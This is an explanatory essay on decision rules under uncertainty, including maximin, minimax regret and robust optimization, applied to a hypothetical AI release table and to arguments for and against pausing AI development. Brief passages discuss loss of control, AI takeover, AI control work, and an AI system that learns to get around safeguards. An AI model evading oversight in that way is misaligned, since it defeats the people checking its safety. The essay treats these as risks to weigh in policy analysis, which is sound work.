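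Sunstein gives a similar example about regulation. Compared with banning a new technology, allowing it might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator who follows maximin bans it to avoid the $10 million loss. If society can easily bear a loss of that size, Sunstein would consider the opposite rule, maximax, and choose the option with the best possible outcome.

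Here are his two questions applied to the release table:

| Step toward caution | Improvement in the worst payoff | Payoff given up if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| From release now to limited release | 940 | 30 |
| From limited release to hold | 50 | 80 |

Moving from full to limited release adds much protection for a small sacrifice, while moving from limited release to a hold adds less protection and requires a larger sacrifice. A regulator who reasons this way would therefore stop at limited release. The protection and sacrifice at each step are the same L and G that determine the break-even probabilities. The method works without probabilities only when one of these two numbers is clearly larger, and it requires people to agree on how much worse one outcome is than another.

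Sunstein also describes a society that faces many hazards. Some could be catastrophic, but their probabilities are unknown. An equal number would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, and some of these have a 90% chance of occurring. Under maximin, the society might spend everything on a single potential catastrophe and have nothing left for disasters that are almost certain.

Even so, he ends by defending strong protective measures when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions as a result, he writes, "so be it". This is easy to accept when precautions impose little burden, but much of his article is about precautions that impose a larger one.

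### Does an AI pause meet Rawls's conditions?

Rawls's condition that probabilities cannot be reliably estimated fits the most powerful future systems best. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. The condition fits many ordinary decisions less well, because developers can measure how often a model lies about its work or ignores an instruction. It also does not fit people who are nearly certain of disaster, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI. They do not need maximin, because with disaster almost certain, expected-value reasoning also favors a ban under most assumptions about the payoffs.

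Few people would deny that human extinction is an intolerable outcome, but they disagree about whether it is a credible one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) considers it credible that people could lose control of advanced AI and be killed or disempowered. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, suggests that anyone who finds this silly should consider what evidence would change their mind. Gardiner's test has no numerical threshold, so it cannot settle whether the outcome is credible. Two people may accept his principle and still disagree about a pause because one thinks the scenario is far-fetched.

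The condition on gains is the hardest one for a pause to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Bostrom adds that life without advanced AI is not a safe minimum, because without it everyone now alive will still die of other causes. He argues that old, sick or poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people can wait. Giving priority to the worst off, as Rawls's theory of justice does, therefore strengthens the case for launching sooner. This is awkward for anyone who relies on Rawls to defend a long pause.

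How much people give up in a pause depends on how long it lasts and what it still allows. A delay of a few weeks nearly satisfies the condition, while a permanent ban clearly does not. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to give up only systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable at once, and to build AI tools instead. If such tools could provide most of the medical benefits, people would lose little by giving up the riskier systems. Carlsmith suspects they would lose more than the proposal's supporters hope.

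### When both choices could end in catastrophe

Maximin works only if at least one option has a tolerable worst outcome. Suppose a careless rival may release a dangerous model, causing a loss of 1000 units whatever the developer in the release table does. Every option then has a worst payoff of −1000, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret still selects limited release, because a loss that is the same under every option creates no regret.

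A small change in the payoffs reverses the maximin choice. Suppose the rival's model would do slightly more damage if the developer has held back, perhaps because the developer's own model could have helped with defense. The worst payoff from holding becomes −1001, and holding is no longer the maximin choice because of a single unit of loss in a scenario whose probability nobody knows.

Pausing AI development and continuing it could each plausibly lead to catastrophe. If a country pauses, a less careful one may build a dangerous system first, but its rivals may feel threatened if it continues. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that other states may take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see its AI development as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the country could make itself safer by giving its rivals good evidence that it will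 not use its AI to threaten their existence.

The same difficulty affects any precautionary principle that applies to every risk at once. Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that universal precaution would forbid every option, including doing nothing. People who get guidance from such a principle have usually left out some of the risks.

Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is, as a simple model of Carlsmith's shows. Suppose a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Extinction is possible in all three cases, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another, but anyone who wants to survive should strongly prefer the last. Carlsmith adds that if the competitor is going slowly, each country may have good reason to go slowly too, even without a treaty. If the competitor is rushing,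 the same reasoning favors rushing.

### What an unneeded pause costs

The most direct loss from pausing a system that would have been safe is the delay of its benefits. Carlsmith estimates this loss from the yearly death rate, about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people (0.75%), and an assumed 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, he says, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

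If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a planner who counts only present lives would wait until the risk from AI fell to about 7%, and one who counts only humanity's survival would wait until it fell to about 1%. Bostrom and Carlsmith reach different conclusions partly because Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high. Carlsmith favors a delay of at least a few years if a pause would work perfectly. He also warns against demanding a formal proof of safety before ending a pause, because other dangers continue in the meantime.

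A pause can also slow learning. Bostrom notes that during a long pause, the world gets no chance to adapt to weaker AI systems before stronger ones arrive. A ban that covers research on existing models could block the safety work it was meant to make time for. Carlsmith therefore wants any system of restraint to allow such research and to have a way of approving new models.

Approval is hard to arrange between rival countries. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods without passing them to competitors, as aviation and drug regulators do. An international inspectorate that included Chinese staff would need to see American companies' methods to judge their safety, and the United States would probably assume the methods had leaked.

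Development may also move to people who take less care. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work underground or into less cooperative states. A pause that exempts national security could shift AI from civilian companies to the military, with less transparency and more emphasis on destructive uses.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, if the leader stopped, a group with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. If efficiency improved sixfold each year instead, catching up would take about 15 and 31 months, respectively. A pause might slow this progress, since fewer people would be working on AI and they would have less computing power for experiments.

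Progress in training methods can cause a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. Suppose a government stops large training runs for three years, but researchers keep improving their methods, halving the computing power needed every eight months. When the ban ends, the existing chips can do what would have taken about 23 times as many at the start. New chips built in the meantime would add to the jump. Bostrom calls this stored-up capacity an overhang, and fears that it could make the next advance more dangerous than steady progress would have been. Carlsmith suggests that limits on computing power could become stricter as methods improve, and that restraint should apply again at each new level of capability. Both measures would reduce the jump, but someone would have to enforce them for longer.

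Many of the other dangers on Bostrom's list are political. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to support one later. The same may happen if people call for a pause, nobody listens, and no disaster follows. Badly written rules could burden companies with paperwork without reducing the real risks. The campaign for a pause could turn violent, or lead AI companies to unite defensively and sideline their safety researchers.

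Restraining AI can be dangerous even when it succeeds. Enforcing a worldwide pause could require a powerful surveillance system, and Carlsmith finds the monitoring needed to detect every secret research project "extremely scary". He worries most about restraint that concentrates power over AI in one country or project, or that lets authoritarian states overtake democracies.

Bostrom expects fewer of these problems when a leading developer slows down on its own, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. But a company with a three-month lead can pause for only about three months without falling behind. A government moratorium can last longer but creates more risk of bureaucracy and military control. An international ban could prevent work from moving abroad, but only if strictly enforced, and it is the most likely of the three to become permanent.

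### Measured costs of past precaution

Most of these costs are forecasts, but Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 is one case in which researchers could measure the harm from a precaution directly. Utilities replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear plants. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses these price increases to estimate how much less electricity people consumed and how many more of them died during very cold weather.

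"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident led to at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which contain about 28% of the country's population. For comparison, it cites 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation around the plant and a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from radiation. It concludes that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident.

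The evidence that higher prices caused deaths is stronger than the comparison with the accident, which the abstract of a later version omits. The evacuation was a precaution, so counting deaths from it as deaths from the accident makes the accident look worse. But the comparison also leaves out any second accident the shutdown may have prevented. The shutdown was meant to reduce that risk, though the risk was presumably small.

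Japan's experience applies best to AI systems that people already rely on. If a government switched off a model that hospitals used to schedule operations, patients could suffer much as people did when they could no longer afford to heat their homes. Holding back a new model takes away nothing that people already have, although it may still keep them from getting something new, such as a cure.

Research on drug approval is a closer match for delayed benefits. In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated the economic gains from earlier access to drugs and converted them into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. This range is therefore not a count of patients saved. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs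 submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even under extreme assumptions, those drugs accounted for about 56,000 lost years of life.

How strict drug approval should be depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the standard of evidence that minimizes the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes a trial. The best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual standard. An AI regulator could similarly accept more risk from a model that helps treat a fatal disease than from one that writes advertisements.

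Drug regulators have advantages that AI regulators lack. A harmful drug injures only the people who take it, doctors can stop prescribing it, and trials show roughly how often it causes harm. The drug research is a reasonable guide to AI risks such as bad medical advice, because investigators can count injuries and a company can withdraw the product. But nobody can calculate an upper limit like 56,000 years of life for a system that might escape human control.

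These studies also show only one kind of mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the serious harm caused by ignoring early warnings. For example, British factory inspectors described the dangers of asbestos in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's case for restraint begins with the time it takes to make AI safe. If developers need two years to make the next system safe and competition allows them only one, they will build an unsafe system, however good their research is. He writes that people who oppose restraint but accept that this situation is realistic are in effect planning to die if it occurs.

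His main recommendation is that governments gain the ability to slow AI down if stronger evidence of danger appears, which he calls "building the brakes". This is a much weaker demand than a pause today, and it avoids most of the downside of delay. The brakes may also be harder to build later. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how world events and changes in AI development could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

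Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about rules within a single country, though less so than about international agreements. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed with dangerous development until a neutral third party had certified its safety, as with aircraft and nuclear plants. His approach to limits between countries relies on advanced AI needing large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. He thinks a large coalition could use this to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

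Supporters of a pause often respond to worries about over-restriction by arguing that people can lift an unnecessary pause but cannot reverse extinction. LSE's *Risky Business* makes the general point with the idea of ruin, a state from which a system cannot recover. Neither higher electricity prices nor slow drug approvals threatened ruin. The argument is strong for a short hold on a system that might cause irreversible harm, and expected-value reasoning also supports such a hold, because waiting keeps both options open.

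The case for restraint is weaker for long pauses, because some of their effects are also permanent. People who die while waiting for a cure do not benefit when the pause ends, and a democracy that loses its lead to an authoritarian state may never regain it. A temporary pause can also become permanent without anyone choosing it. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who fully intends to enter cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. In the release table, the developer loses only 10 units with each hold, but after ten in a row it has lost all 100 units that a safe model would have brought.

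## Rules between the worst case and the average

Experts who cannot agree on the exact chance that a model is dangerous may still agree that it lies between 1% and 10%. A regulator who uses maximin ignores that agreement, while one who uses expected value needs a more exact figure than the experts can give. Economists and operations researchers have developed rules for this kind of partial knowledge. Most of these rules have an adjustable setting, such as the width of the range, that makes the decision maker more or less cautious, and someone has to choose and defend that setting.

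### The lowest expected value in a range

The best known of these rules is maxmin expected utility, which comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision maker keeps a set P of probability distributions instead of just one, works out each option's expected value under every distribution in the set, and judges the option by the lowest of these values:

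choose c to maximize min over p in P of Σ p(s) · w(c, s).

If P contains a single distribution, this is the expected-value rule. If P contains every possible distribution, it is maximin, because one of those distributions gives the worst state a probability of 1.

Here are the lowest expected values in the release table for three ranges:

| Chance of danger | Release now | Limited release | Hold |
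|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | **78** | 67.4 | −10 |
| 1% to 10% | −10 | **57** | −10 |
| 1% to 70% | −670 | −21 | **−10** |

A developer who follows this rule releases the model in full if the top of the range is 2%, limits the release if it is 10%, and holds the model if it is above 61.5%. The bottom of the range makes no difference, because no option does better when the model is dangerous than when it is safe. A developer who puts the chance of danger anywhere from 0% to 10% therefore makes the same choice as one who is sure it is 10%. That is hard to defend if most of the evidence points to the lower end.

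As with a single estimate, the decision depends only on which side of each threshold the top of the range falls, so a rough comparison is sometimes enough. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, study decisions about infrastructure such as power stations, and point out that a planner can build the set of probabilities from judgments that one scenario is less likely than another. Suppose regulators agree only that the model is more likely to be safe than dangerous. The top of the range is then a 50% chance of danger, where limited release is worth 5 and holding is worth −10, so a regulator who would have held the model under maximin allows a limited release.

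Using a range of probabilities also partly answers Savage's complaint that people who follow the worst-case rule never learn from tests. The safety test described earlier misses one dangerous model in a hundred and wrongly fails one safe model in twenty. If the model passes and the developer updates every probability in the range by Bayes' rule, an upper bound of 50% falls to about 1%, and the developer can then release the model in full. But an upper bound of 100% stays at 100% however many tests the model passes, and a developer who uses pure maximin always has that upper bound.

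### Why people might reason this way

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of bets that a single probability cannot explain. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people do not care which color they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn. If they thought red had less than an even chance in the second urn, they should prefer to bet on black there. Someone who thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the second urn are red, and who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning, gives either color a 40% chance there and so prefers the first urn for both.

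Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms, or basic requirements on a person's preferences. One axiom, which they call certainty-independence, was new. It says that a person prefers option f to option g exactly when they prefer a mixture of f and some fixed payoff to the same mixture of g and that payoff. The classical axiom requires this for mixtures with any third option, even an uncertain one. The weaker version leaves room for hedging. A stake split evenly between red and black in the unknown urn pays half the prize whichever color is drawn, and a cautious person may reasonably prefer that to betting it all on one color.

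Anyone who satisfies the axioms behaves as if they were using the rule with one particular set of probabilities. But Manski notes that such theorems help us interpret choices and do not prescribe them. A regulator who finds the axioms attractive still has to decide which probabilities to include in the set.

Some economists also think that looking only at the lowest value is too pessimistic. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses a rule called α-maxmin, which gives a weight of α to the lowest expected value and 1 − α to the highest. If the chance of danger is between 0% and 10%, a developer who uses this rule releases the model in full when α is below about 0.31 and chooses limited release when α is higher. In the release table, the rule is equivalent to using a single probability of α × 10%, so people who disagree about the probability can disagree about α in the same way.

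Another alternative, the smooth model, uses every distribution in the set. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a decision maker who gives each distribution a weight, then averages a function φ of the expected values. The more φ curves, the more the decision maker dislikes options whose value depends on which distribution is correct. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to a 1% and a 5% chance of danger. Full release is worth 89 at 1% and 45 at 5%, for an average of 67, while limited release is worth 68.7 and 63.5, for an average of 66.1. Full release has the higher average, but if φ is the square root, limited release ranks slightly higher because its value varies less.

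### A margin of error around an estimate

In distributionally robust optimization, the planner starts with a best estimate and guards against every distribution within a chosen distance of it. In Anderson and Zachary's version the planner solves

min over x of max over p in P of Σ p(s) · f(x, s),

where f(x, s) is the cost, or the regret, of decision x in state s. When f is a cost, this is maxmin expected utility with the signs reversed. The estimate and the distance give the planner a systematic way to build P.

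A common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p̂ is the estimate and q is another distribution, it equals

D(q, p̂) = Σ q(s) · ln[ q(s) / p̂(s) ].

D(q, p̂) is zero when the distributions q and p̂ match and grows as they move apart. The planner picks a radius ρ and includes every q for which D(q, p̂) is at most ρ.

Suppose the developer's estimate of the chance of danger is 1%. Full release stops being the best option at 3.1%, and the distance from 1% to 3.1% is

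0.031 · ln(0.031/0.01) + 0.969 · ln(0.969/0.99) ≈ 0.014.

A developer with a radius larger than this switches to limited release. Holding becomes the best option only at a radius of about 2.17, more than 150 times as large.

A radius of 0.014 is small in terms of evidence. The divergence measures how strongly each new observation favors q over p̂, on average, if q is correct. If the true rate of danger were 3.1%, a researcher would need about 210 comparable models before the evidence favored that figure over 1% by 20 to 1. No developer has released that many comparable models, so one who puts the chance of danger at 1% has little basis for ruling out 3.1%. This is a better argument for limited release than a general appeal to caution.

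The method cannot account for a danger to which the estimate gives a probability of zero. Every distribution that allows for that danger is infinitely far from the estimate, so no radius is large enough to include one.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

A decision maker can also keep a single probability estimate but consider only the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, which bank regulators call expected shortfall, is the average payoff over those outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

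At a 1% chance of danger, the worst 5% of outcomes from full release consist of the 1% in which the model is dangerous and another 4% in which it is safe. Their average is

(0.01 × (−1000) + 0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = −120.

The same calculation gives 44 for limited release and −10 for holding, so a developer who uses this measure chooses limited release.

Averaging over the worst 5% of outcomes is much more cautious than it might sound. In the release table, it has the same effect as multiplying the chance of danger by 20, up to a maximum of 100%. The developer stops choosing full release once the estimated chance of danger exceeds about 0.15%, and starts holding at about 3.1%. Once the chance reaches 5%, the worst 5% of outcomes are all disasters, so the result is the same as under maximin.

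Greater risk aversion can also move a person from maximizing the average to guarding against the worst case. Anderson and Zachary consider a person whose utility for a payoff z is 1 − exp(−kz), where a larger k means more aversion to risk. As k grows, the worst state increasingly dominates the calculation, however small its probability, until the person follows the worst-case rule. This gives some support to the economists who told Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin.

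With the release table and a 1% chance of danger, such a person switches to limited release when k is about 0.0017 and to holding when k is about 0.092. At 0.092, the person would refuse a coin toss that could lose them 8 units, no matter how much they could win. Few companies make decisions this way, so a developer who holds the model for this reason should expect questions about its other decisions.

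The next table compares the settings at which the choice changes, assuming a best estimate of 1% for every rule except maxmin expected utility, which uses only the range.

| Rule | Adjustable setting | Switch to limited release | Switch to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Top of the range | 3.1% | 61.5% |
| Distributionally robust optimization | Kullback-Leibler radius | 0.014 | 2.17 |
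| Conditional value at risk | Share of outcomes averaged | 32% | 1.6% |
| Expected utility with risk aversion | k | 0.0017 | 0.092 |

Limited release is the best choice for a wide range of settings in every row, so two developers could use different rules, disagree considerably about how cautious to be, and still make the same decision.

### The price of robustness

Protection against bad cases usually lowers the expected payoff. Bertsimas and Sim (2001) called this loss "the price of robustness" in their paper *The Price of Robustness*. They studied linear optimization problems in which a planner maximizes a total under constraints, such as a limited budget, without knowing some of the numbers exactly. A method from the early 1970s guarded against errors in the numbers but gave a worse result if the original numbers were right. Bertsimas and Sim worried that such protection could be too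 conservative, so they made its level adjustable.

An uncertainty budget, usually written Γ, is the largest number of uncertain quantities that the planner assumes will take their worst values at once. The planner finds the plan that does best under that assumption. If Γ is zero, the planner trusts every estimate, and if Γ equals the number of uncertain quantities, the planner assumes they all take their worst values together.

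Suppose a release would bring 70 units and depends on ten safeguards, each of which reduces the payoff by 20 units if it fails. If all ten fail, the payoff is −130, which is worse than the −10 from holding. With a budget of three failures, the worst payoff is 10, so the developer goes ahead. If each safeguard fails independently 5% of the time, the chance that more than three fail is only about 0.1%. But an AI system that learns to get around one safeguard may get around the others in the same way, and then a budget of three offers much less protection than it would if failures were independent.

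In the release table, the price of robustness is the expected value that the developer gives up by choosing a safer option. At a 1% chance of danger, the developer gives up 20.3 units with limited release and 99 with holding. By holding, the developer gives up 78.7 more units but gains little extra protection, because limited release already removes most of the possible loss.

The price of robustness, meaning the expected value given up for protection, depends on the estimated probability of danger. A developer who puts that probability at 5% gives up nothing, because limited release already has the higher expected value. Two people can therefore agree on how much protection they want but disagree about how much expected value it gives up, so anyone who quotes a price of robustness should also give the probability estimate behind it.

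### How an unused option can change the choice

Minimax regret led to limited release in the original release table. Suppose that someone now proposes a crash program to build defenses against dangerous AI. It would waste 400 units if the model is safe, but bring a gain of 200 if the model is dangerous, because the defenses would also work against other models. The best payoff in the dangerous state rises from −10 to 200, and so the regrets change:

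| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1200 | 1200 |
| Limited release | 30 | 260 | 260 |
| Hold | 110 | 210 | **210** |
| Crash program | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The developer now holds the model instead of releasing it to vetted customers, even though nobody chose the crash program and the payoffs of the other options have not changed. Adding the crash program would not have changed the decision under maximin, or under expected value at a 1% chance of danger.

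The independence of irrelevant alternatives is the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the decision maker picks the new option. Anderson and Zachary note that people have known since Savage's 1951 paper that minimax regret violates it. They warn that firms competing for public contracts could exploit this by proposing projects they do not expect to win. Similarly, a company that wanted a regulator to hold back a competitor's model could submit an ambitious defense plan just to raise the standard of comparison.

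Comparing options two at a time can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose that three plans have these payoffs in three equally credible states: 1, 2 and 3 for plan A; 2, 3 and 1 for plan B; and 3, 1 and 2 for plan C. Between A and B, the largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so A is better. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

Defenders of minimax regret say that its dependence on the menu has limits. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms from 2011 by the economist Jörg Stoye that together imply the rule. Under one of them, adding an option cannot change the choice if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well, unless the decision maker selects the new one. The crash program matters only because it is the best option if the model is dangerous. If its payoff in that state were −10 or lower, adding it would change nothing. A regulator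 can therefore block much of the gaming by checking whether an option could really deliver its best payoff, and by fixing the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets.

A defender can also argue that the change of choice makes sense. If 200 units were available in the dangerous state, a limited release that loses 60 falls much further short of what was possible than it seemed to before. This argument is persuasive when the added option is serious, but less so when the payoffs are guesses, because an optimistic guess about a plan that nobody intends to carry out can determine what happens to the model.

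Anderson and Zachary also tested how well minimax regret does on average. They drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three decisions in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax cost and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimized expected cost would average 0.325. Minimax regret therefore exceeded this minimum by only about a fifth as much as minimax cost did. The exact ratio means little for real decisions about AI, where losses are much more lopsided, but the result shows that a rule that doesn't use probabilities need not do badly on average.

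More generally, Anderson and Zachary conclude that any rule that does not amount to assigning probabilities will violate some plausible axiom of rational choice. Manski concludes from the same difficulty that when no option dominates the others, a planner can call a choice reasonable but not optimal.

### Wide ranges and an AI pause

All of these rules produce a choice even when the range of probabilities is wide. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that sometimes neither option is better. One of his examples is whether working toward a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that threatens humanity's future. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might also backfire, for example by creating an overhang or letting less careful developers get ahead. Even after much thought, a person may be unable to say which effects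 are stronger and have no reason to call them equal.

DiGiovanni represents this state of mind by a set of distributions, in which the probability that a pause reduces the risk runs from, say, 45% to 65%. He then applies a rule called maximality, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the stakes are the same in both directions, pausing has the higher expected value at 65% and continuing has it at 45%, so the rule favors neither. DiGiovanni offers this as an illustration and says he is not confident that beliefs about a pause should be this indeterminate.

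Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is exactly indifferent should come to favor one option when a small new argument for it appears. DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter in favor of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The extra signatures are slightly more evidence for a pause, but they may not settle the question for someone who had no idea how to weigh the larger considerations. More research may not settle it either, if the answer also depends on questions that nobody can resolve.

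DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further and says that people have not thought of many of the outcomes that matter. He works through a numerical example about AI control, meaning techniques for keeping an AI from causing harm even if it has harmful aims. In one version, this work lowers the chance that AI takes over from humanity by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a future under benevolent people by 1 point. If a benevolent human future is worth 2 units and an AI takeover is worth 0.7, the work has a value of +0.0058. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the value is −0.0122. DiGiovanni invented the numbers and argues that nobody has good grounds for choosing between them.

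The argument is about the total effect of an action on everyone, for all time. Over a shorter horizon, DiGiovanni accepts that people can often make justified comparisons: no sensible distribution implies that walking blindly into traffic is safer than using the sidewalk. For a regulator, whether a model will help criminals steal money next year is a much easier question than how a pause will affect the distant future. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, adds that people who cannot compare total consequences can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

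In the release table, maximality gives more guidance than it does in the pause example. At every chance of danger between 1% and 10%, limited release has a higher expected value than holding, so the developer can rule out holding. The choice between full and limited release remains open, because full release is better at 1% but worse at 10%. With maxmin expected utility, the developer would choose limited release, because that rule includes a decision to be cautious, which maximality leaves to the developer.

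One objection to DiGiovanni is that skilled forecasters who give exact probabilities do much better than chance, even on hard questions about world politics. If so, a best guess about a pause should be better than no guess. He replies that nobody has evidence of similar skill at forecasting the far future, and that a good record on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. This doubt is reasonable for a pause's effects over centuries but weaker for its effects over the next few years.

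The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, held a competition in August 2026 for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays and that Elliott Thornley won first prize. Thornley argued that even someone with a wide set of distributions can rule out more options by considering lotteries. Suppose the developer in the release table could also run a tiny pilot, worth 20 if the model is safe and −32 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is anywhere from 1% to 70%. The pilot is better than limited release near the top of the range and better than holding near the bottom, so neither option alone rules it out. But a lottery with a 40% chance of limited release and a 60% chance of holding is worth 22 if the model is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, so it rules out the pilot by being better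 in both states.

Magnus Vinding objected that under maximality, a clear preference can disappear because a single probability distribution ranks the options differently. He proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favors an option, for example by dividing the gap between the midpoints of two ranges of expected value by the sum of their half-widths. With a 1% to 10% chance of danger, full release is worth between −10 and 89, and limited release between 57 and 68.7. The formula gives limited release a preference of about 0.42, where 1 would mean the ranges just touch.

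The three judges, including DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds. According to *Results*, one judge thought that being best under a single distribution is weak support for an option, because the option may be terrible under another. For example, one distribution might favor staying at a fairly responsible AI company, while another implies that the employee should leave and campaign for a pause. Another concern was that the edges of the set are too vague for a measure like Vinding's to give clear answers.

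*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, another reply written for the competition, proposes comparing worst cases instead. If development continues, the worst case is that people build and use a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with human interests, before anyone notices the misalignment. If careful developers pause, reckless ones may build the same system anyway, and the capabilities that careful developers have accumulated will be released all at once when the pause ends. The reply judges these outcomes equally severe, so this comparison also ends in a tie. It then suggests asking how far each worst case could be reduced by practical measures, such as testing and staged release if development continues, or agreements and safety rules during a pause. The question is sensible, but the reply leaves it to people in the industry to answer.

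The reply also describes DiGiovanni's rule as stricter than it is. It says an option must do better in every scenario, but the rule requires only that the option have a higher expected value under every distribution. If the chance of danger is between 1% and 2%, full release has a higher expected value than limited release under every distribution in that range, even though it is far worse if the model is dangerous.

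Maxmin expected utility does not give a stable answer in the pause example either. Suppose that pausing is 1 unit better than continuing if it reduces the risk and 1 unit worse if it increases the risk. If continuing has a fixed value of 0, pausing is worth between −0.1 and 0.3, and the rule favors continuing. If pausing has the fixed value instead, continuing is worth between −0.3 and 0.1, and the rule favors pausing. The result depends on which option the analyst treats as the safe baseline, which is what the two sides in the pause debate disagree about.

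Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only the differences between options. Pausing can fall short of the better choice by at most 0.1 in expected value, and continuing by at most 0.3, so a person who minimizes regret pauses. DiGiovanni mentions minimax regret as a possible option when maximality gives little guidance, but he would probably not accept this calculation. When the stakes are equal, its result depends on whether the midpoint of the range is above 50%, and he objects to relying on midpoints because they change with how people break a question into parts. Taking the midpoint of each assumption about a pause and then combining them could give a different figure from taking the midpoint of the final range.

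## Caps and speed limits on AI developers

The rules so far assume that the decision-maker also controls the model, but a regulator usually does not. The developer builds the system, learns about its dangers first and decides how far to develop it, while the regulator can only set the terms the developer works under. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the terms that best protect society when the regulator does not know what the developer will find out.

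### The regulator's problem

The two economists describe a technology by its level, which could be the computing power used in training or the number of people who use a model. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. Raising the level makes a beneficial technology better and a harmful one worse. The level can never fall, because people cannot unlearn how to build something.

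At any given belief about the danger, the developer wants to go at least as far as society does, because it may bear only part of the harm, collect an outsized share of the gains, or be racing against rivals. If v is society's payoff, the developer's is g(v), where g is an increasing function that curves upward, so losses count for less relative to gains. The developer also learns privately about the danger as the level rises, and stops when it no longer expects to gain by continuing.

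The regulator chooses a tax φ(l) for each level l at which the developer might stop. This covers fees, subsidies, rising taxes and bans, since a ban is in effect an infinite tax. The regulator wants the φ with the largest value of

min over F of E[v(θ, l*)].

Here θ is the true state, F is a way the developer might learn, and l* is the level at which the developer then stops. A stronger version also takes the minimum over the developer's possible preferences.

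The release table can be turned into a problem of this kind. Let l be the scale of the release in tenths, from 0 to 10. Society's payoff is 10l if the model is safe and −10l² if it is dangerous, so a full release still brings 100 or −1000. At a 10% chance of danger, society's expected value is

0.9 × 10l − 0.1 × 10l² = 9l − l²,

which peaks at 20.25 when l is 4.5. A developer that bears only a tenth of the losses expects 9l − 0.1l², which keeps rising up to l = 10. Without regulation it releases the model in full, and society expects to lose 10.

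### A fixed fee and a hard quota

In the original version of the paper, the best rule charges the developer a fixed fee to begin and no marginal tax as the level rises. The developer must stop when the level reaches a hard quota, whatever it has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out a new financial product under light rules but within strict limits.

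The proof is easiest to follow without the fee. The developer may know nothing that the regulator does not, and then no rule can do better than a regulator who picks the level directly. No rule can therefore guarantee society more than 20.25 in the example.

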